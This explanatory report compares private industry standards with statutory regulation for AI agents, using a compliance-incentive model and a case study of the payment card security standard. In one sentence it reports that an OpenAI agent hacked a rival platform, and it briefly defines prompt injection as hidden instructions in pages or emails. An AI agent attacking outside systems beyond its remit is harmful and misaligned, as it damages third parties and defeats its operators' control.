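# Industry standards or government regulation for AI agents

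## What are the two ways of setting safety rules for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on outside systems, such as websites, accounts or code, with little human direction. Rules for its safe use can come from a private body or from the state. A private standard is a specification from a non-government body. It binds a firm only through a contract, pressure from customers and partners, or a law that adopts it. Under statutory regulation, a legislature or an agency it has empowered makes rules backed by legal penalties. The core protocols of the internet are private standards, while rules on medicines and aircraft are mostly statutory. Either approach could apply to agents, and most regimes in practice combine elements of both.

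### What an agent is and who runs it

The term "AI agent" is loosely defined. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products at the end of 2025, set four conditions. The system had to do most of a task without waiting for its user. It had to plan how to reach a broad goal, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It had to be able to change something outside itself, so it needed write access to a computer. And it had to handle loosely described tasks of more than one kind. A plain chatbot fails the third condition because it only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it.

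By February 2026 agents could work for hours at a stretch, debugging code, managing email and shopping, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe how the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. This division of labour is awkward for regulators. For example, a bank that tells an agent to clear a backlog of complaints does not know in advance which records the agent will open or whom it will write to.

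Several firms are usually involved in one agent. The developer builds the model, and the deployer runs an agent on it, for itself or for customers. For example, HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, offers agents that run only on OpenAI's models, and its business customers write the instructions and choose what triggers the agent. OpenAI is the developer, and HubSpot and its customer more or less share the deployer's role. (The EU's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider", and Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firm in the middle, such as HubSpot.) An agent can also affect people who never chose it, such as the owner of a website it visits.

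Knowledge is divided in the same way. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users know what they will use the models for but not how the models tend to fail. A rule that addresses only one group will miss something that another knows or controls.

### The requirements at issue

Most proposed requirements for agents are ordinary engineering and record-keeping. The most basic is a limit on what the agent may do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises firms to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and to enforce the limit with access controls because an instruction in the prompt may fail. One company in the guide, the business software maker Dayos, sorts its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake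 could do. Its agent handles about 60% of them alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which include security changes.

Identity and authorisation come next. Identity establishes which agent is acting and on whose behalf, and authorisation determines what the agent may do. IMDA's sensible rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The technical work is unfinished: in a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Their project also starts with agents inside a company and leaves for later the outside agents from untrusted sources, which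 website owners have most reason to worry about.

Logging means keeping a record of what each agent did and under whose authority, in a form that nobody can alter without detection. A stop control lets a person halt an agent mid-task or take it offline. Testing before release checks whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy, uses its tools properly and resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Incident reporting means informing an authority, or the people affected, when something has gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent hacked a rival platform, according to a newspaper report that Reed and colleagues cite.

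### Who writes standards

"Standard" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes standards from the many statements of AI principles because a standard turns a principle such as accountability into steps that someone can verify.

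A standards development organisation writes standards by consensus under open or accredited procedures. Examples include the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Circular No. A-119*, a US federal policy from the White House budget office (OMB), lists five requirements for such a body: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. US law also gives standards development organisations legal protection. Contreras (2019) describes an antitrust case over a group that set standards for testing antivirus software and whose principal members included the antivirus maker Symantec. The group claimed this protection, but the Justice Department replied that whether it was a standards development organisation was still an open question of fact.

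An industry consortium is a standards body that its member companies govern. It is worth distinguishing from other standards development organisations because the type of body determines who gets a say, though some writers, including Mueller and Yoo, treat consortia as one type of such organisation. *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* (Updegrove, 2014) draws on its author's work as a lawyer for more than 100 standards bodies, mostly consortia. It explains that nearly all consortia charge a fee to take part, and that they began to appear in the early 1980s because the older bodies were so slow. Updegrove saw little point in seating non-technical people in a consortium's working groups, but he allowed that balance among interests may make good sense for safety and health standards. For those standards, the American National Standards Institute, which accredits US bodies,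 has historically applied a stricter test, under which no single interest may hold more than a third of the seats. An agent safety standard from a consortium of AI companies would fail that test because those companies would hold all the seats.

### Standards that connect and standards that protect

An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. For agents, the main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives an agent a uniform way to find and use outside tools and data. Nobody has to force a firm to adopt it, because ignoring it would cut the firm's product off from things its customers want. A safety standard lowers the chance of harm, but much of that harm would fall on people outside the firm, so the firm pays for testing that mostly benefits others. Mueller and Yoo, who argue for private standards, concede this point and give the example of a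 standard against algorithmic bias, which may do nothing for a company's profits in the short run.

Firms' practices show this pattern. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 20 supported MCP, while only three had documented safety testing by a third party. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could use to verify them, while six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. The comparison is rough because the team read public documents and did not test the products, so some firms may have done more than they disclosed. Not every interoperability standard has caught on, either. Six agents supported Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

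The stop control is an exception. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented one, the same number as supported MCP. It is a safety feature, but it also helps to sell the product because customers want to be able to stop an agent that is going wrong. The distinction that matters is therefore whether the firm can capture the benefits or they go to others, and a standard's name is only a rough guide to that. Adopting a connection standard can also sometimes bring a safety measure with it. Booth and colleagues note that MCP uses OAuth, an established authorisation standard, as its main way of controlling what an agent may reach, so firms that adopt MCP to connect their agents also get some access control.

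### Four tasks

Any regime involves four tasks: writing the rules, getting firms to adopt them, checking whether firms comply, and punishing those that do not. Checking compliance is called conformity assessment, and it can take the form of a firm's own declaration, an outside audit, or a public inspection. Private and public actors can divide the four tasks in almost any combination.

The EU's harmonised standards mix the two approaches. The European Commission requests a standard, and recognised European standards bodies write it. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, according to the European Ombudsman, a manufacturer who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legislation. A firm that doesn't follow the standard must show compliance itself, which is a strong reason to adopt it. Public authorities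 keep the power to punish. One such standard, on quality management under the AI Act, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The United States reaches a similar result in a different way. OMB directs federal agencies to use private consensus standards in their regulations instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Even when a standard is voluntary, the government can still punish firms that falsely advertise that they follow it, and Mueller and Yoo want it to do so.

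Singapore's guide reverses the arrangement, since the government wrote it, with feedback from more than 60 companies. It is advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Private organisations handle nearly every stage of the payment card companies' security standard, including penalties. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that both writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under the supervision of a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American stockbrokers.

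### When a firm complies

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual way of thinking about punishment in 1968, in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach". He treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty and the chance of suffering it. For a firm that faces a standard, a simple version of the same reasoning gives a compliance condition:

*b* + *pS* > *c*

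Here *b* is the private benefit of complying, *p* the chance that someone detects a breach and acts on it, *S* the loss to the firm if that happens, and *c* the cost of complying. The product *pS* is the expected penalty. The firm complies when the left side is larger.

A hypothetical deployer is considering two standards, each of which would cost it $2 million a year. The numbers below are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

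| Case | *b* | *p* | *S* | *b* + *pS* | *c* | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability standard, no enforcement | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Safety standard, weak enforcement | 0.3 | 5% | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | No |
| Safety standard, more checking | 0.3 | 20% | 10 | 2.3 | 2 | Yes |
| Safety standard, larger loss | 0.3 | 5% | 40 | 2.3 | 2 | Yes |

The firm adopts the interoperability standard without being required to, because the extra sales more than cover the cost. It ignores the safety standard unless the expected penalty exceeds 1.7 million dollars. An enforcer can exceed that threshold by catching more than 17% of breaches at the existing penalty, or by raising the penalty above 34 million dollars at the existing rate of detection. Ignoring the standard saves the firm 1.7 million dollars but may do more harm to others, for example if compliance would spare outsiders 6 million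 dollars of harm a year.

Raising the penalty, *S*, adds no deterrence once the penalty exceeds what a firm can lose. A start-up worth 15 million dollars cannot lose 40 million, so past the point of bankruptcy only a higher probability of being caught, *p*, will change its behavior. Larger penalties therefore can't always replace more inspectors, even though the two are equivalent in theory and larger penalties look cheaper.

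The loss can be a fine, a cancelled contract, or a refusal of service by a gatekeeper, meaning a firm whose service others cannot do without. It can also be a court judgment because, as Mueller and Yoo note, a court may treat adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. The condition is a simplification, since it assumes that managers know *p* and *S* and care only about averages. Some firms follow good practice out of professional habit, without doing the calculation.

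For agents, *p* is the difficult term. A website owner who cannot tell an agent from a human visitor cannot report the agent, and an investigator without logs cannot trace what it did or for whom. Identifying agents and logging their actions are therefore safety requirements that also help detect breaches of the other requirements. Firms that expect a penalty have some reason to resist both requirements.

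### What "credible" means

A regime can credibly set safety requirements for agents if the body behind it can do five things. It must write rules that reduce harm when firms follow them. It must detect breaches and impose a loss that matters to the firm, whether a giant or a start-up. It must resist capture, in which a rule-writer comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to constrain, or of one faction among them. And it must revise its rules before agents change so much that the rules no longer fit.

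Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. If *p* is zero, the size of *S* makes no difference, and a rule that misses the real danger protects nobody, even if firms follow it faithfully.

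## What is the case for private standards, and what is the case for law?

Most people in this debate think AI agents need some rules, but they disagree about who should write them and who should punish the firms that break them. Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, want private bodies to lead. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants a public regulator to back any standard.

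### Private standards as the least bad option

Mueller and Yoo doubt that any regime, including private standards, can be expert, quick, democratically accountable and cheap to enforce all at once, because the procedures that make a rule-writer accountable also slow it down. They therefore compare private standards with government regulation as each works in practice, on four dimensions. This is meant to avoid what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one. They mostly leave out mixed regimes, which limits the comparison because most existing regimes are mixed.

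Private standards and regulation differ first in how decisions get made. Firms can ignore a poor private standard, but if a regulator mandates a poor specification, every firm has to follow it until the regulator changes it. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let police read encrypted messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it and few firms adopted it, but a mandate would have spread the flaws everywhere. Private standards also have to compete. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth on range and speed to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, though many people had expected Bluetooth to win. Standards bodies compete for participants too. Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of the slow pace at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

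A regulator could set a target instead of specifying methods, as regulators do for air pollution. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this would work for AI, whose harms are hard to reduce to one measure. They add that a vague target backed by penalties would burden small firms most, because they cannot afford specialists to work out what it requires.

Mueller and Yoo argue that governments will always lag behind industry in expertise. They cite a figure that new AI PhDs could earn up to $800,000 in the private sector, and they note that an expert on medical diagnosis systems may know little about self-driving cars. The firms that build and run AI systems also see the failures first. Mueller and Yoo expect the public to accept a standards body's rules more readily if it includes civil society groups alongside these firms.

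Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards can adapt faster than law, and their first example is the EU's AI Act. European officials spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would have a single use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. Mueller and Yoo make a similar complaint about laws that tie duties to the computing power used in training. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post from July 2026, similarly warned that a safety standard from the US administration might be irrelevant by September. Mueller and Yoo concede that private bodies can also act too early, as ISO did with its failed OSI network protocols.

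The last of the four arguments concerns scale. A law usually applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it, while a firm anywhere can adopt a private standard, and talks between governments on digital rules have repeatedly stalled. This argument looks like the weakest of the four. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does, because a developer can adapt a system for one country without breaking it elsewhere. States also interfere in private standards bodies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, in one leadership election at a mobile network standards body, delegates from Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted for a candidate from Huawei. Agents strengthen the argument somewhat, however, because an agent run in one country can act on a website in another.

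Under this proposal, government would still hold firms to their commitments, correct market failures and stop powerful firms from abusing the standards process. It would also keep formal regulation in reserve.

### What Mueller and Yoo concede

The most serious concession is that private standards are voluntary, so a firm can ignore them or choose the least demanding standards body. Mueller and Yoo offer three replies.

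Mueller and Yoo rely most on the threat of regulation. A firm that expects a heavy-handed law if the industry behaves badly has a reason to accept a stricter standard now. They cite a study of corporate environmentalism in support, and they want officials to keep the threat believable by periodically reviewing whether to intervene.

They also point to general law. A lender that uses AI must still obey anti-discrimination laws, and a firm whose careless use of AI injures someone can be sued for negligence.

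Their answer to the race to the bottom is more speculative. They imagine companies leaving for a lenient standards body while academics and civil society groups stay and write a stricter standard. The companies would then have to defend their choice in public, and a backlash could lead to the regulation they had hoped to avoid.

Mueller and Yoo also concede that industry may dominate the process. Large firms employ people to work only on standards, and a firm can steer a specification to raise smaller rivals' costs. Under ISO's definition of consensus, a body could in theory approve a standard over the objections of most of its civil society members, if they made up 15% of participants and nearly everyone else agreed. They would fix this by requiring consensus within each stakeholder group. They note that agencies face the same pressure, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times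 as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups.

They also expect rivalry among firms to help, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and application makers want different things and will check one another. That is plausible for disputes over revenue but much less convincing for safety, where the firms may all prefer cheaper testing and the people who would benefit from more of it have no part in setting the standards.

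### The case for law

In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Blair Levin warned of a "race to the bottom" in which some firms cut corners and the rest of society suffers the consequences. They wanted an enforceable agreement on safety standards that would apply to every firm. A uniform rule also helps careful firms, because their competitors can no longer gain an advantage by skipping safety tests.

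Firms that adopt a standard voluntarily can also drop it. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of Meta, which disclosed the training data for its first LLaMA model in a model card, a document describing the model, but did not do so for Llama 2. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, claims more broadly in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* (2026) that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. After AI executives proposed a standards body to the G7 leaders in June 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

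Another argument for law is that standards involve value judgments, and voters can remove a legislature that chooses badly but not the board of a standards body. For example, a standard for agents that screen loan applicants might have to set how many honest people an agent may wrongly reject for each fraud it prevents. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but their expertise does not tell them which balance is fair. Mueller and Yoo agree that technical standards contain such choices, but they trust an open process to settle them. Brookings also wants civil society in the process, but with governments overseeing it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, go further and argue that only legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI.

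Law can also give authorities the power to investigate a firm that doesn't want to cooperate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists what European authorities may do under the AI Act and the EU's product safety rules. They can demand documents and datasets, see source code under certain conditions, inspect premises without notice, order a recall and impose fines. A private body can demand some of this by contract, but only from firms that have signed. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which 24 developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it still has to obey the AI Act.

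Wheeler supports regulation without being committed to its traditional form. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Wheeler, 2024) rejected a licensing agency as impractical and anti-competitive, and called for a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce technical and behavioural standards. Wheeler and Levin wanted a supervised process for writing standards and a market that rewards firms for exceeding them. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) again argued that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest.

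Wheeler is therefore closer to Mueller and Yoo than the titles suggest, since both sides want experts to write standards and the state to back them. They differ on timing: Wheeler would have the state enforce standards from the start, while Mueller and Yoo would have it wait to see whether private standards fail. Agents could cause a good deal of harm during that wait.

### A legal standard that needs no specification

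Mueller and Yoo's best argument against law is that legislators cannot write technical specifications that last. Reed and colleagues propose a rule that contains none. An AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. (This is a standard in the lawyer's sense, an open-ended test such as "reasonable care", which is almost the opposite of a technical standard.)

Under this test, if a bank's complaints agent sent one customer's records to another customer, experienced complaints handlers would tell the regulator or the judge whether a competent employee would have done the same. The law would not need to mention models or computing power, and nobody would have to amend it when the technology changed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already has a rule of this kind for self-driving vehicles, which aims at safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful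 and competent human drivers". Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, Reed and colleagues would let regulators set a numerical minimum and raise it over time. They also allow for exceptions. For example, patients might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists were scarce and the system was much quicker.

The test has gaps. An agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices, and although each error might be no worse than an employee's, no employee could make so many. The test also works best after something has gone wrong and depends on records of what the agent did, so it cannot replace requirements for logging or testing. Reed and colleagues offer it as a workable answer until better measures exist. They accept that it leaves developers and users uncertain about what the law requires, which is Mueller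 and Yoo's complaint about vague targets. Microsoft, which sells agents, funded Reed and colleagues' research, and the test would leave firms that use agents with roughly the risk they already bear for their employees.

### If the threat of law is weak

Mueller and Yoo's argument depends on firms believing that bad behaviour will bring regulation. Even when they do, the threat is a flawed incentive because a new law would apply to the whole industry. A firm that adopts a safety standard pays the full cost of doing so, while every firm shares the benefit of a lower chance of legislation.

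The hypothetical deployer from the previous section, which needed another $1.7 million a year to make the safety standard worth adopting, shows the problem. Suppose that a new law would cost each firm $15 million, and that adoption by the whole industry would cut the chance of that law from 50% to 10%. Each firm then gains $6 million if everyone adopts. But one firm's decision moves the chance by only its own share of those 40 points. (The table assumes that all firms count equally.)

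| Case | Fall in the chance of a law when one firm adopts | Worth to that firm | Does it adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 firms, credible threat | 13.3 points | $2.0 million | Yes |
| 20 firms, credible threat | 2 points | $0.3 million | No |
| 3 firms, weak threat (10% falls to 2%) | 2.7 points | $0.4 million | No |

A credible threat of regulation can therefore influence a handful of large developers, since each knows that its own conduct may decide whether regulation follows. It has much less effect on a large number of deployers, and a weak threat doesn't work on either group.

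Mueller and Yoo's other replies do not solve this problem. Public backlash matters to firms partly because it could lead to regulation, so it matters less when regulation is unlikely. General law still applies, but a negligence claim usually depends on whether the firm could have foreseen the harm, and Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many AI errors could not have been foreseen. Mueller and Yoo also count it as an advantage that private standards need little administration while the second Trump administration is hostile to regulatory agencies. But that hostility would lead firms to discount the threat of regulation.

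In the summer of 2026, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about cyberattacks drove both interventions, and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind favoured outside testing of advanced models before release. So the US government can frighten the largest developers. But it lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and it had not tied them to any published standard. Fear of an unpredictable order gives a firm more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to adopt a particular rule on logging or permissions. The interventions also did not affect the thousands of firms that only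 deploy agents.

### If no agency is capable

The case for law is also incomplete, because it lacks a regulator that can do the work. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, a podcast interview with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), Wheeler argued that existing US agencies lack the culture, structure and staff for agile regulation, and that the job would probably need a new agency.

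The EU has created such an office, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough. The European AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, employs 30 people mainly to study the risks of agents. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000 in base pay. The UK's AI Security Institute offers $126,000 to $175,000 for similar work, and AI companies' European offices commonly pay $241,000 to $422,000. The British salaries suggest that the AI Office's low pay is partly a choice, since a public body can pay more without matching the companies.

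Without capable inspectors, the law mainly binds firms that would have behaved well anyway, and they pay for the paperwork. A weak agency also has to rely on the companies for its judgements. Gardhouse and colleagues write that providers usually assess their own compliance with the AI Act, and that the code of practice lets them choose the measures they consider "appropriate". This gives firms back much of the discretion that the law was supposed to remove.

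Legislators can reduce the demands on an agency by letting injured people sue, which the AI Act does not do, or by requiring outside audits. A test like Reed and colleagues' would also help, because courts could draw on the knowledge of ordinary professionals and would need fewer AI specialists. All of these measures still depend on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to an AI agent.

### Where the sides disagree about facts

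Much of the argument would shrink if both sides agreed on five factual questions.

1. Can private bodies punish? Most of the leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but a 2026 article in Lawfare points out that it has no statutory authority and cannot make anyone join. A body that controls something its members need could be much stronger.
2. Do states punish? The European powers are formidable on paper. What matters for deterrence is how often authorities use such powers, and whether they use them against large firms.
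3. Who is captured? Mueller and Yoo show that industry lobbies agencies heavily, but they also grant that companies decide outcomes directly inside a standards body, where an agency at least stands between them and the rule.
4. Who is faster? Private bodies avoid the formal steps of lawmaking but still have to reach consensus. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and Gardhouse and colleagues name late technical standards as a key reason.
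5. Do agents pass through a gatekeeper? If most agents depend on a few model developers, cloud companies or payment networks, those firms could enforce a private standard by refusing service to anyone who breaks it. Wheeler and Levin drew attention to the opposite possibility, open-source models that anyone with the skills can alter. An operator who runs such a model on its own computers may need nothing that a developer could withhold, and a regulator might struggle to find that operator at all.

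## How do card companies make merchants follow a security standard, and does it work?

Card companies can enforce a private security standard because almost every merchant needs to take cards. They hold the banks that handle a merchant's card sales responsible for the merchant's security, and the banks pass that duty on to the merchant by contract. This works well for getting merchants certified as compliant. It is much less clear that certified merchants follow the standard, and there is little causal evidence on how many thefts the arrangement has prevented.

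### The standard and the chain of contracts

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how any business that stores, processes or transmits card data must protect it, from large banks to one-person web shops. Five card brands, Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB, founded the council that maintains the standard. Its twelve requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, stored card data, encryption in transit, malware, secure software, limits on who can see card data, user identification, physical access, logging, regular testing and security policy. Several resemble requirements proposed for AI agents, especially those on access limits, identity, logging and testing.

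The amount of checking depends on how many card transactions a merchant handles. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, give levels that roughly match most brands' programmes:

| Level | Card transactions a year | Questionnaire and remote scan | On-site audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Yes | Required |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Yes | Sometimes required |
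| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Yes | Not required |
| 4 | Under 20,000 | Yes | Not required |

Most merchants are small, so most never see an auditor. They fill in a questionnaire about their own security, and a scanning company probes their website from outside every three months.

The council writes the standard and approves the auditors and scanning companies, but it leaves penalties to the card brands. The brands have contracts with banks and hold those banks responsible for their merchants. Visa's rules, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee set them out in *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2014), required each American bank to "ensure that its Merchants and Agents comply" and let Visa fine the bank if a merchant had been careless. The merchant's bank, known as the acquiring bank, puts the same duty into its contract with the merchant and can require the merchant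 to repay any penalty. The merchant chooses and pays its auditor or scanning company and sends the results to the bank. If it sends nothing, the bank can close the merchant's account, leaving it unable to take cards.

Visa doesn't have to find or inspect millions of shops, because each shop's bank already knows the shop and handles its money. That also makes penalties easy to collect. After a theft of card data from the retailer Genesco, two card companies collected penalties by having its card receipts withheld, according to Genesco's accounts. A public regulator would normally need a court's help to collect from a firm that refused to pay.

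A merchant can buy the certificate without fixing its security. The scanning services that Rahaman and colleagues priced cost between about $240 and $2,995 a year, which is cheap compared with losing the ability to take card payments. But the merchant pays for a flaw that the scan misses only if thieves break in and an investigator traces the theft. Suppose fixing such flaws costs a shop $10,000 a year, and it faces a 1% annual chance of a breach followed by a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $2,000 a year, so the shop saves money by getting certified and leaving the flaws alone. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal consequence for giving untrue answers on the questionnaire, only a possible fine if a breach followed.

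### How Visa penalised Genesco

Genesco, which had 2,440 shops at the time, fought one of these penalties in court. In December 2009 intruders logged in to its network through an outside supplier's account and installed software that copied card data on its way to the banks. The theft lasted a year. Card issuers noticed fraud on cards that had all been used at Genesco, and in June 2010 Visa alerted Wells Fargo, one of Genesco's two acquiring banks. Genesco then hired Trustwave, an investigator approved by the council. In January 2011 Trustwave reported that Genesco had failed three of the twelve requirements and that each failure had contributed to the theft.

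Visa charged the two banks $13.3 million, and the banks recovered it from Genesco under their contracts. Only $10,000 of this was a fine for failing to ensure compliance. Visa described the rest as reimbursement to the banks that had issued the stolen cards, for counterfeit purchases and related costs. More than 99.9% of the charge therefore shifted losses from the card issuers to the merchant.

Under the recovery programme that Visa applied to US banks, a violation of its security rules was a condition of this reimbursement. Visa also decided whether a violation had occurred, which put it in an awkward position. In July 2011 a Visa employee reviewed Trustwave's report, agreed with two of its findings and rejected the third, noting that separating the card systems from the rest of a network "is not a PCI DSS requirement". Visa went ahead that November. The banks could appeal, but only to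 Visa. They and Genesco gave up the appeal in October 2012, complaining that Visa had refused them information and that the process favoured Visa. (The court recounted these events to settle a dispute over documents and made no findings of fact about them.)

The penalty was also slow, coming in January 2013, two years after Trustwave's report, according to eWeek, which cited Genesco's lawsuit. Genesco had no contract with Visa, so it sued on claims it had taken over from the banks. In July 2013 the judge refused to dismiss part of the case. He held that the charges might be an unenforceable penalty under California law because they might bear no relationship to actual losses, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Genesco Wins One, Loses One in Its Case Challenging PCI DSS Fines* (2013). In November he refused to give Genesco an early judgment. The two sides settled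 in May 2016, before any trial, and Genesco recorded a gain of $9.0 million, about two-thirds of what it had sought.

The penalty also depends on the wording of each contract in the chain. Spec's, a Texas chain of liquor shops, was not complying with the standard when attackers stole card data from it. Visa and MasterCard imposed charges, which its payment processor tried to pass on to Spec's. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* explains that a US appeals court upheld a multimillion-dollar judgment for Spec's because of the language in its agreement with the processor. A private body that set large penalties for firms running AI agents would face the same limits, because a court might refuse to enforce a penalty or a firm's contract might not cover it.

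### Heartland and the meaning of a certificate

In January 2009, Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest payments processor in the United States, disclosed a large theft of card data. It had been certified as compliant since April 2008. In March 2009, Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another processor that had suffered a theft, from its list of compliant companies (CU Times, *Visa pulls Heartland from security standard compliant list*, 2009).

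The companies and Visa disagreed about what the certificates had meant. Richey, a Visa executive, acknowledged that Heartland had passed its assessment but blamed "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance", according to *Visa security summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009). ITPro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant* quotes RBS WorldPay as replying that it had made no change to its systems that would have undone its certification.

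Visa had a point, because an assessor sees a company for a limited time and the company's security can get worse afterwards. But if every breach is taken as proof that the company had stopped complying, no breach can count as evidence that the standard was too weak or that the assessor missed something.

Visa stopped short of its strongest sanction, which was to cut Heartland off. It let Heartland keep processing payments under strict risk controls (Electronic Payments International) and said that merchants would not risk fines for using it (iTnews, *Heartland again PCI compliant*). *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List* (Dissent, 2009) reported that Heartland soon passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May. Cutting Heartland off would have disrupted the many merchants that relied on it, so the threat was much less believable than it would have been against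 a corner shop. A gatekeeper that tried to discipline a leading AI developer would probably have the same trouble. Heartland did, however, agree in January 2010 to pay up to $60 million to the issuers of Visa cards (Visa, 2010).

### Do certified firms comply?

The longest run of figures comes from Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard and sells advice on compliance. It uses draft reports from interim checks done some months before a company's final annual assessment. The figures below are from its *2024 Payment Security Report*.

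| Year | Companies with every control in place | Share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment, but by 2023 about six in seven were no longer fully compliant at the interim check. Verizon blames part of that year's fall in compliance on the move to a new version of the standard.

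The decline was probably less severe than it looks, because a company fails if it is missing a single control. The twelve requirements contain 79 detailed items. A company with an independent 99% chance of keeping each item in place would have all 79 in place 45% of the time. Companies were missing a smaller share of controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though far fewer had every control in place.

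The samples are also small, so much of the year-to-year change could be chance. The main 2023 percentages are consistent with a group of about 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant, and those for 2022 with a group of about 34. The data cover only organisations that went through a full assessment, which small merchants usually don't need, so they are of little use for judging the average web shop.

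Compliance varied widely between requirements. In 2023, 90.5% of the companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, but only 60.3% met the one on logging and 47.6% the one on regular security testing. Testing had the lowest rate every year from 2014. A company can mostly set up encryption once, but it has to keep repeating its tests, and an annual assessment is a weak way to make sure it does. Rules for AI agents would rely heavily on logging and testing, which many of these companies did not fully meet.

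Rahaman and colleagues studied smaller merchants, and their first experiment tested the scanning companies. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. A remote scanner could detect 29 of these, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those. The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the council. They fixed whatever each service told them to and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

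All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best found 21 of the 29 flaws, and the worst, which the council had not approved, found seven. The certified versions of the shop contained between seven and 25 flaws. None of the services noticed that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption. Some also passed the shop despite problems they had found, which is harder to excuse. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix. The paper's abstract says that none of the six fully followed the council's guidelines, but its detailed results show that only five fell short. The sixth missed several flaws but required a fix for every one it found.

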